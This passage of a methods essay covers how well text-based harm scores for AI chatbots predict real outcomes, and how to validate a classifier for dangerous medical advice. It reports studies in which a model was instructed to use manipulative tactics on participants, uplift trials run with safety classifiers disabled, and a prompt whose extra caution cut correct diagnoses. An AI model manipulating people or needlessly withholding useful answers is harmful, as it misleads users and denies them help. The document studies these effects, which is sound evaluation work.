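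A score can also improve without changing the outcome. If a model gives 1,000 flagged answers a month, 900 of them might contain nothing usable. An update that stops 800 of those 900 would cut the flagged rate by 80% but leave all 100 usable answers in place.

A correlation across users between flagged conversations and delayed care would not show that lowering the score reduces delays, because users with flagged conversations might already have been more likely to avoid doctors. The developer would need to compare several versions, ideally with users assigned to them at random, and see whether the versions that lowered the score most also reduced delays most. Medical statisticians similarly compare a surrogate with an outcome across many trials.

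### Health costs in place of health needs

As discussed earlier, health costs failed in practice as a proxy for health needs when used to choose patients for extra care. The evidence comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), for which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital and the scores a commercial algorithm had given them.

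The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. In a simulation that gave places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

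To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. When a model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, 26.7% were. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's maker on a label that combined health and cost. With this label, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score was 84% smaller.

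This is a very clear case of harm from a wrong label, and it was fixable because the hospital had records of what mattered. Most developers who run a harm classifier over chatbot conversations have no comparable records.

### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

For dangerous knowledge, the second step of the chain is whether the model adds to what the user could already do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure this directly and call it *harmful capability uplift*. Their measure is a ratio,

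U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without AI may still use search engines and other ordinary tools. A U of 1 means that the model adds nothing. They also recommend testing the model alone, to see whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on its answers.

The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead when few people succeed unaided. If AI raised a success rate from one in a million to five in a million, U would be 5. If it raised the rate from 20% to 60%, U would be only 3, though far more people would have gained the ability. When nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite even if the gain is tiny, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning in itself.

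Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much language models help novices with biology tasks, using many of the same mid-2025 models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult problems on a computer, some taking up to 13 hours. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The tasks modelled stages in making a virus, and the main outcome was completion of three core tasks.

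| Task | Without AI | With AI | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5% | Over 17% | About 3.4 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, one of the three (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |

(Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.)

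Novices using AI beat experts on three of the four computer-based tests for which the researchers had expert scores. But in the laboratory, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had picked models that did well on biology benchmarks and had turned off the safety classifiers. In a survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Neither the benchmark scores nor these forecasts predicted the laboratory results well.

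The transcripts and surveys suggest some reasons. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. In the computer study, too, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one set of tests, the best model scored 0.605 by itself, while assisted novices averaged 0.422.

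The laboratory trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people finished that the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further through almost every stage of the work. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, and the trial is evidence against an effect that large for novices with those models. We can't infer from it how much today's models, which are much more capable, would help.

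The two studies also differed in their participants and in what counted as success, so we can't attribute the whole gap to one being done on a screen and the other in a laboratory. But one of Zhang and colleagues' tests is consistent with the chain. Everyone in that test had received the key published paper, and the group with AI did no better than the group without AI (0.534 compared with 0.582). The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that test, so access to the paper may not be the only explanation.

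### Manipulative text and changed minds

Just as the outcome of laboratory work depends on skill, the outcome of manipulation depends on whether the other person is persuaded. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro about a policy, an investment or a health supplement, while others read cards that argued for one side. The researchers then measured whether people's views had changed and whether they would act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

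The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. For some participants, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the policy conversations, a language-model judge found at least one such tactic in 30.3% of responses with those instructions and 8.8% without them. The first version therefore scored more than three times as high for manipulative text, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Both were more persuasive than the cards on several measures.

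One possible reason is that different tactics had opposite effects. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, which were among the most common tactics, and more in conversations that disparaged other groups. A score that counts instances of any tactic adds these together. The correlations were exploratory, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two versions were equally persuasive. In finance, the manipulative instructions did strengthen beliefs more often, but the team had not validated its judge on those conversations and so reported no text score to compare.

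Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself, whether or not it succeeds, because it bypasses a person's reasoning. The text score measures that harm fairly directly, but it is a poor guide to the harm that occurs when people end up believing or doing something against their interests.

### Emotional conversations and wellbeing

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports both text scores and questionnaire outcomes for the same people. In this trial by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and completed the full 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Automatic classifiers looked for emotional cues in the conversations, such as expressions of affection. Participants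 answered questionnaires about loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

Across participants, people who used ChatGPT the most triggered the classifiers more often and reported more dependence. Comparing the assigned topics gave a different result. People assigned personal topics triggered the classifiers most, but for a given amount of use they reported less dependence and less problematic use than people with no set topic. They also reported more loneliness. The text scores therefore pointed in the right direction for loneliness, but not for dependence or problematic use.

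Comparing classifier rates in ordinary traffic can mislead about whether voice or text is riskier. In the trial, people assigned to voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those assigned to text, for a given amount of use. But in a separate sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. People who choose to talk to a chatbot are probably different from people who type, and random assignment removes that difference.

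Adjusting for how long people used the chatbot weakens these comparisons, because the assigned voice or topic may have affected usage time. The advantage of personal topics also faded with longer use. The classifiers detect emotional content, which is not necessarily harmful, so we should not expect them to track harm closely.

The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT at all was good or bad for people, because every participant had a chatbot. Its full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found that participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but the holidays or the season could explain both changes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a comparison group, who played word games for three weeks while others talked to a companion chatbot.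 It found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

### Chains of proxies in safety benchmarks

Few benchmarks try to link their scores to outcomes. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which a set of prompts stands in for a kind of harm and a score stands in for the response to those prompts. They found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. They note that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the two are related.

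They also show what it would take to fill in the missing steps. As an example, they estimate how much a medium-sized AI service might pay each year because attackers get its model to reproduce copyrighted text.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attacks on which the model fails | 0.6% |
| Queries that are attacks of this kind | 1% |
| Infringements that lead to legal action | 0.2% |
| Queries a year | 3.6 million |
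| Typical damages | $31,591 |

Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year. Only the first number comes from a safety benchmark. The second is the share of queries that look like any sort of jailbreak, so it overstates the share that concern copyright. With damages at the high end of the range in the legal data, about $2.9 million, the result would be over $1.2 million. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as a rough illustration, and it is useful mainly for showing each assumption.

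The calculation also assumes the other factors stay fixed when the failure rate changes. An update that halved the failure rate would halve the expected cost only if the remaining failures were just as likely to end in court. If the update mostly stopped the model from reproducing obscure works whose owners never sue, the expected cost would hardly change.

Models with the same failure rate can cause very different amounts of harm. In the same paper's test of replies to teenagers about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

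### When nobody can measure the outcome

Outcome studies are slow and expensive, and for the worst harms they would be unethical. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. Companies have usually released newer models by the time a trial like that is published. Akbulut and colleagues could not try to manipulate people into ruinous investments, so they used small bonuses and invented funds. Nobody will run a trial in which participants try to make a real weapon. A developer who has to decide next week whether to release a model may have only text scores to use.

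This is a good argument for using text scores, but it applies much more to some harms than to others. Loneliness and delayed medical care are common enough to study in a few thousand volunteers, and a company with millions of users could study them while the product is in use. For rare and catastrophic harms, text scores and safe stand-in tasks may be the only evidence available before the harm occurs.

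Vaccaro and colleagues suggest two ways to improve that evidence. One is to choose stand-in tasks that require similar skills and resources to the dangerous task, and to check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on another. But the full check requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task too. They propose starting with pairs of similar tasks that are safe to run, which leaves open whether the relationship holds for the dangerous task. Their example of an acceptable correlation, 0.25, is also low, since the stand-in would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target task.

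The other suggestion is to forecast uplift from benchmark scores,

U ≈ β₁ × (benchmark 1) + β₂ × (benchmark 2) + …,

with the weights β estimated from past trials. Researchers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast crossed a threshold. This is close to the test of a surrogate across versions, and it would reward benchmarks that actually predict something. But it needs many more trials than exist. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, with reported values of U between 0.94 and 2.5, and only one has released its data.

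A low text score may be more informative than a high one about harms that require a correct answer. If skilled testers try hard and still can't get correct instructions from the model, it probably fails at the first step toward the harm. If they do get correct instructions, they still don't know whether the later steps would succeed. A low score can also mislead, because a person using a model may do better than the model does alone. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, model-assisted novices scored 0.278 while the best model alone scored 0.211, though a few of the participants had found the questions online.

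## How should a study test whether a classifier measures harm in a deployment?

The developer of the hypothetical health chatbot has a classifier that flags about 1% of conversations, and needs to know how far to trust it. No single test can show this for every purpose. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that validity depends on the claim, since the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The developer should therefore start by deciding what it wants to claim.

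### The claim and the decision

Before collecting any data, the developer writes down a claim and the decision that depends on it. For example, it might claim that the chatbot gave dangerous advice to wait in at most 0.2% of June's conversations, and commit to withdrawing its June update if the evidence doesn't support that. A real developer would have to justify the 0.2% limit based on how serious the delays could be and what users would do without the chatbot. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise advise setting the tolerable risk first and asking for stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater.

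They also ask whether the claim is about something people can observe directly (a *criterion*) or something abstract (a *construct*). Dangerous advice is close to a criterion, because clinicians can read a conversation and judge whether the advice is dangerous. "The chatbot is safe" is about a construct and would need evidence about many other harms. The classifier's flag is neither, so the study has to show that the flag predicts whatever the claim is about.

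| Claim | Study that could support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice (detecting examples) | Clinicians read flagged conversations | They find no dangerous advice in them |
| The new version gives it less often than the old one (ranking systems) | Random assignment of users to versions, with the classifier's errors measured on each | The errors differ enough to reverse the order |
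| It occurred in at most 0.2% of June's conversations (estimating a rate) | Clinicians read random samples of June's flagged and unflagged conversations | The upper limit of the estimate is above 0.2% |
| Versions with lower scores cause fewer delays in care (predicting injury) | Random assignment to several versions, with follow-up of what users did | Scores fall but delays do not |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* asked five chatbots 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis and found unsafe or potentially misleading content from all of them. It states that this does not establish a stable ranking or real-world safety.

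### Defining and labelling dangerous advice

A conversation might count as dangerous if the user reports symptoms for which a clinician would recommend care within a stated time, and the chatbot advises waiting longer. The definition covers only the advice, not any delay in care that follows. It also has to settle cases such as a chatbot that corrects itself two messages later or says to see a doctor "if it gets worse". The study then estimates the share of June's conversations that meet the definition. If the developer can't read temporary chats, its claim has to exclude them.

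The labellers should be people who regularly decide how urgent a problem is, such as emergency doctors, family doctors and triage nurses. Two of them label each conversation independently and a third settles disagreements. They see the conversations in random order and aren't told the classifier's score, which version of the chatbot was used or why the conversation was included.

Hiding the classifier's verdict from annotators can slow them down. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled emotions in short texts, first with a language model's answers in view and then without them. Working without the answers took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the team went back to showing them. Showing the answers is a reasonable way to get labels quickly, but if the purpose is to measure the classifier's errors, labels that lean towards its answers will hide some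 of those errors.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) shows how much the checking procedure can affect the results. Its team rechecked a judge, this time hiding the judge's outputs from the annotators and including rejected cases in the sample. Precision was 46% and recall was 4%, a large change from an earlier check. Hiding the outputs may explain only part of the change, because the annotators had brief instructions and agreed poorly with one another (kappa was 0.135).

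The rule for scoring agreement also affects the result. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), two medically trained annotators agreed about safety guidance in 57% of 88 conversations. The judge agreed with one of them in 66% and with the other in 76%, but counting a match with either as agreement raised the figure to 92%. The judge rated 69% of the conversations "Strong", while people rated 48% "Strong" after settling their disagreements.

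Comparing a classifier with a majority vote can also raise its measured agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed more with the majority vote of human coders than with individual coders, by 0.08 on average on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. To find out whether the classifier is as good as a clinician, the developer should compare both with a panel that does not include that clinician.

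Clinicians also make mistakes. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had three physicians check a judge of overconfident medical answers. One physician called 6% of one set of answers unsafe and later 88% of another, giving nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 answers. Afrasyab excluded that set of labels. The chatbot's developer should write its rules for excluding labels in advance, and could mix in conversations with known answers to check that the clinicians are paying attention.

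Some conversations will be impossible to judge. Afrasyab dropped 21 of 90 answers for this reason, and two automated judges had both labeled a disproportionate share of them unsafe. Dropping such cases can make a system look safer, so the developer should calculate the rate twice, first counting them all as dangerous and then all as harmless.

### Why flagged conversations are not enough

Suppose the chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations in June and 1,000 of them contain dangerous advice. The classifier flags 10,940 conversations, including 950 of the dangerous ones, but the developer knows only the number of flags.

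If clinicians read every flagged conversation, they will find the 950 dangerous ones, for a precision of 8.7%. But they can't measure recall, because they won't see the dangerous conversations the classifier missed. Medical researchers call this *partial verification bias*. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) address it in algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. They recommend reading all the flagged records and a random sample of the unflagged ones, then weighting each sampled record by the number of unflagged records it represents.

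If a is the number of dangerous conversations among the flagged ones, N the number of unflagged conversations, m the number of those that clinicians read, and c the number of misses they find, then

estimated recall = a / (a + c × N / m).

Here N is 989,060, so if m is 3,000, each conversation in the sample represents about 330. The sample has an 86% chance of containing none of the 50 misses, which gives an estimated recall of 100%. If it contains one, the estimate drops to 74%, so a sample of this size cannot give the true recall of 95%.

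Leaving out the weights would be worse, because the false positive rate would appear to be 77% instead of 1%. The rate would be inflated because the 13,940 conversations that clinicians had read included every false alarm but very few of the harmless conversations the classifier correctly passed.

A sample with no misses still leaves room for many. If 0.1% of the unflagged conversations were dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none about 5% of the time, so 0.1% is the 95% upper limit. That is roughly 990 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 950 / (950 + 990), or 49%. (Tang and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which would lower the limit to 44%.)

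This is poor evidence that the classifier catches most dangerous advice, but it is enough to support the developer's claim. At most about 1,940 conversations were dangerous, or 0.194% of the total, just under the 0.2% limit. However, there is a 14% chance that the sample contains at least one miss, which would raise the upper bound on the rate above 0.2% even though the true rate is 0.1%.

Measuring recall takes far more reading. To show that recall exceeds 90%, clinicians would have to read about 28,000 random unflagged conversations without finding a missed case, and there is a 76% chance that they would find at least one. Estimating recall to within about five percentage points would require reading roughly 64,000 such conversations.

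The classifier is still useful for choosing which conversations to read. A sample of 1,000 flagged and 3,000 unflagged conversations gives an estimate of the overall rate about as precise as one from 40,000 conversations drawn at random from all of June.

Mistakes by the clinicians can make the estimate unreliable, since one harmless conversation wrongly labelled as dangerous in the unflagged sample would add 330 cases to it. Tang and colleagues assume that the people reading the records make no such mistakes. The developer can't assume that, so a third clinician should check every apparent miss, even if the first two agree.

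### Sampling near the threshold

Most of the classifier's misses may score just below its threshold. Suppose 50,000 unflagged conversations score in that range and contain 45 of the 50 misses, with the other five among the remaining 939,060 unflagged conversations. If clinicians read 1,500 conversations from each group, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 68, compared with 128 for a simple random sample of 3,000.

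*Counting the Uncounted* sampled in a similar way, choosing many crash reports with ambiguous scores and some at random from both ends of the scale. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes using the method to measure recall on online platforms.

The gain in precision depends on where the misses are. If they were spread evenly over the unflagged conversations, the standard error would rise to about 173, higher than with the simple random sample. An even spread is plausible for this chatbot, since warm, fluent reassurance may get a very low score.

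Sampling near the threshold also weakens the guarantee about conversations with scores further from it. The table shows the minimum recall the developer can claim with 95% confidence if clinicians read every flagged conversation and find no misses among the unflagged ones they read.

| Unflagged conversations read | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 3,000 at random | 49% |
| 28,000 at random | 90% |
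| 1,500 near the threshold and 1,500 of the others | 34% |
| 3,000 at random from the 90,000 in which the user reports a symptom | 91%, if the rest contain no misses |

The last design looks best because dangerous advice to wait, as defined here, requires a symptom, so a broad search for symptoms could rule out most conversations before anyone reads them. If there were 50 misses among the 90,000, clinicians would usually find one or two. Finding two would give an estimated recall of 94% with a lower limit of about 84%, which is far more informative than the estimate from the simple random sample.

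But the search can miss relevant conversations too. A message such as "my arm's been weird since lunch" may not match any listed symptom. The developer can either read some of the excluded conversations or limit its claim to those the search found.

Tang and colleagues suggest reading a random pilot sample of unflagged records to estimate where the misses are, then concentrating the remaining reading there only if the expected gain is large enough. In their simulations, this helped when misses were concentrated among high-risk patients and made little difference otherwise. But they simulated conditions that affected 5% to 20% of patients. For the chatbot, a pilot of 1,000 unflagged conversations would have only about a 5% chance of containing any misses, so it couldn't show where they are.

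In any design, the developer has to settle the groups and how much to read before seeing any labels. Every conversation the claim covers must also have a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

### Versions, user groups and new deployments

The developer should report the classifier's errors for each version of the chatbot, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. In Afrasyab's study, the main judge rated more of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers unsafe than a second judge did, by 54 percentage points. For Grok 4.3 the gap was only about five points, so an average of the two gaps would have misrepresented both models.

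If the developer wants to compare two versions of its chatbot, it can measure the false positive rate on each with relatively few labels. It already knows how many conversations the classifier flagged, so it can read a sample of them to estimate what share are false alarms. For a version with a million conversations, reading 1,000 flagged ones is enough to estimate the false positive rate to within about 0.02 percentage points. Estimating the rate as closely from random harmless conversations would take over a million labels. Recall is much harder to compare, for the reasons above. Fiedler warns that failing to detect a difference in a judge's quality between two models does not show that the judge is equally good on both.

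The developer should also report errors by topic, language and age group. Harm is rare in each group, so the study has to plan for enough harmful conversations in each one. If clinicians find 20 dangerous conversations in Spanish and the classifier flagged 18 of them, its recall on Spanish conversations could be from 70% to 97%. Results also depend on whether the study scores single turns or whole conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026), which tests how models respond to people who plan to treat themselves, compares its judge with physicians on 400 conversations and reports agreement separately for individual turns, whole conversations and each model.

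Randomly dividing June's conversations into a development set and a test set would make the classifier look better than it is, because both sets would contain the same users, the same version of the chatbot and the same wave of summer illnesses. A fairer test is to develop the classifier on conversations from January to May and test it on June's. To claim that the classifier will work in other countries or for other clinics, the developer should keep whole deployments out of development and test the classifier on those.

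The number of held-out deployments then matters more than the number of conversations. If the classifier passes in all three deployments tested, and these resemble a random sample of possible deployments, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of deployments where it would fail is still 63%. More conversations from the same three deployments would not lower that limit.

### Setting pass criteria in advance

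The developer should choose the classifier's threshold on the development data and fix it before opening the test set. Otherwise it could try several thresholds and report the one with the best result. It should also write down what would count as a failure. For the claim about June, the criteria might be:

- the upper 95% limit on the rate of dangerous advice is below 0.2%;
- the classifier flags at least 80% of the conversations that clinicians have edited to make the advice dangerous;
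- it gives the same verdict on at least 95% of those they have edited without changing the advice.

These numbers are only examples. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no accuracy threshold can establish validity for every use. The required evidence depends on how severe the errors are, who suffers them, whether anyone can reverse them and what the alternatives are. It also warns against averaging across criteria, because a good result on one could hide a serious failure on another.

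Using separate criteria for different harms is also sensible. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study of answers to medical questions in which judges and people agreed 68% to 99% of the time, depending on the judge and the aspect of safety.

Recommending that studies set criteria in advance does not ensure that they do. Medicine has had STARD, a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, since 2003. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies from a radiology journal and found that only one gave a registration number and fewer than a fifth explained how they had chosen their sample size.

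### Tests the classifier could fail

A classifier can agree well with clinicians by relying on a shortcut, so the developer needs tests that would expose one. The easiest to run is a surface-only baseline, which in this case is a simple rule that predicts the clinicians' labels from message length, punctuation and a list of symptom words.

Paired edits, such as changing "see a doctor today" to "see a doctor next week", test the classifier more directly. With 200 edits that make the advice dangerous and 200 that don't, a detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about four points.

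Afrasyab used a similar idea to check whether a judge was rewarding format. The study tested a prompt that told models to list the available and missing evidence under set headings and to hold back when too much was missing. Afrasyab compared it with prompts that had the same headings but different instructions. The judge rated 23% of answers unsafe when the prompt told models to hold back and 80% when it told them to commit to an answer, so its ratings clearly depended on more than the headings.

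The size of the improvement was less certain. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to the main judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another company. Two physicians reviewed cases that only the main judge had labeled unsafe, and they agreed with the second judge on all 46 they could decide. In a separate sample, chosen without reference to either judge's verdicts, the main judge flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe. With only six cases, its recall could be as low as 61%.

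A second judge is a useful check, but it may share the first one's faults. The chatbot's developer could use a method that doesn't ask anyone whether the text is harmful. One clinician reads only the user's messages and records how soon that person should get care. Another reads only the chatbot's replies and records how soon the chatbot tells the user to get it. The difference between the two times shows how dangerous the advice is. If the classifier's scores don't rise with that difference, the classifier is measuring something else. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that changing the scorer tends to change results more than changing the prompts does, so a new scoring method is probably a stronger test than scoring more conversations the old way.

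The study should also count needless alarm and unhelpful refusals. In Afrasyab's study, the prompt that reduced unsafe answers also cut correct diagnoses from 80% to 50% on cases with enough information. For Gemini, they fell from 75% to 17%. One automated judge produced these figures and no clinician had checked them, but a chatbot that never commits to a diagnosis would score well on a safety measure that ignores lost correct diagnoses.

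### Following up users

The developer has to find out what users did before claiming anything about delayed care. Comparing users in flagged and unflagged conversations would require a large sample, because most flagged conversations are harmless. Suppose that 20% of users would put off seeing a doctor anyway, and that dangerous advice raises this to 40%. Only 8.7% of flagged conversations contain such advice, so 21.7% of users in the flagged group would put off seeing a doctor. The developer would need about 8,600 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 21.7% and 20%.

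A study would need only about 80 users in each group if it compared users whose advice clinicians judged dangerous with similar users who had received good advice. The developer can therefore test separately whether the classifier predicts the clinicians' labels and whether those labels predict delays. Combining the two results assumes that the dangerous advice the classifier catches is as harmful as the dangerous advice it misses. Subtle reassurance might be harder to detect and easier to believe, in which case the most harmful advice would be underrepresented among the flags.

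This kind of study has an ethical limit. If clinicians find a recent conversation in which the chatbot told someone with signs of a heart attack to rest, the developer has to warn that person rather than wait to see what happens. The developer can ask what the user had done before the warning, but this gives an incomplete record of the delay. The developer also needs consent to contact users or look at their medical records, and those who agree may be unusually careful about their health.

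To show that lower scores mean fewer delays, a study would need to randomly assign users to different versions. Suppose one version gives dangerous advice to 10% of users with urgent symptoms and another to 5%. If the advice has the same effect as before, 22% of the first group and 21% of the second would delay. Detecting that difference would take about 26,000 users with urgent symptoms for each version, and comparing only two versions would not show that scores predict delays in general.

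If the developer can't observe any outcomes, it should claim only that it has measured dangerous advice. It can still calculate how many delays would follow from different assumptions. If 5% to 50% of users act on dangerous advice, 1,000 conversations containing it would lead to 50 to 500 delays. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under every credible possibility. If the developer would withdraw the update even for 50 delays, it doesn't need a better estimate. If it would withdraw the update only for more than 200, it either needs a better estimate or has to decide without one and say so.

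### When to repeat the study and what to report

Salaudeen and colleagues treat validation as a continuing process, since a claim can become false when the system or its use changes. Different changes affect different parts of the evidence, so the developer doesn't always have to repeat the whole validation.

| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The classifier, its prompt or its threshold | Run the new classifier on the stored conversations and compare it with the existing labels |
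| The clinical guidance | Have clinicians relabel the stored conversations |
| The chatbot | Draw and label a new sample of conversations |
| The users, such as a launch in another country | Draw and label a new sample, with clinicians who know the local health system |
| The developer starts training the chatbot to get low scores | Draw a new sample and read more of the unflagged conversations |

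Even when nothing seems to have changed, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest have people label part of each day's sample and regularly test the labelling model on new examples labelled by experts. They also fix the model's version where they can, and consider a new test essential after every update. Outside researchers may not know that an update has happened. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice for parents about vitamin D, notes that a chatbot can keep its name while the model behind it changes.

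A developer who reads 300 flagged conversations each month would probably notice if precision fell from 9% to 4%. Reading 300 unflagged ones would reveal almost nothing about recall, because the chance of finding a miss would be under 2%. The paired edits are a better monthly check on recall, although the developer has to write new ones as the chatbot's style changes.

Medical guidelines already cover much of what such a study should report. *STARD 2015*, the current version of the checklist for diagnostic tests, contains 30 items. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, they include the test's intended use, its cutoffs, whether the people interpreting the test knew other results, how researchers handled missing data, and confidence intervals. CHART, a guideline for studies of health chatbots, adds the exact model, how researchers wrote the prompts, and an archive of the responses.

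A report on the chatbot's classifier should also give the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, the selection probabilities, how closely the clinicians agreed before they resolved their differences, and any results that failed the criteria. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend practices for AI evaluation, found wide agreement that reporting is a weak point.

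### Which steps are worth their cost

Clinicians' time is likely to be the main expense. The table assumes that two clinicians spend five minutes each on every conversation.

| Reading | Clinician hours |
|---|---|
| 400 edited conversations | 67 |
| 1,000 flagged conversations | 167 |
| 3,000 unflagged conversations | 500 |
| All 10,940 flagged conversations | 1,823 |
| 64,000 unflagged conversations | About 10,700 |

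A developer who only wants examples of dangerous advice to fix can stop after reading 1,000 flagged conversations. About 87 of them would contain dangerous advice, or one for roughly every two hours of reading. Finding one by reading random conversations would take 167 hours on average.

For any larger claim, the study should start with the tests that take the least work. The surface-only baseline needs no clinicians beyond those who supply the labels, and the paired edits take 67 hours. If the classifier can't distinguish "today" from "next week", the developer can look for a better one before running the rest of the study.

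Hiding the flags from readers is worthwhile even if it adds 50% to the reading time, because a study can't test a classifier against labels that copy it. A claim about the rate also requires the sample of unflagged conversations. But the developer's decision depends on whether the rate is below 0.2%, so it would make little sense to take 10,700 hours to estimate recall closely.

The developer can save time on the flagged conversations instead. Reading all 10,940 of them and 3,000 unflagged ones takes about 2,300 hours and gives an upper limit of 0.194% if no misses turn up. Reading 1,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations takes 1,000 hours and would give an upper limit of about 0.19%. But the larger unflagged sample has a 22% chance of containing a miss, compared with 14%, and a single miss would push the upper limit above 0.2%. The developer would then have to read more conversations,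 under a rule written in advance, or withdraw an update that in fact met the 0.2% limit.
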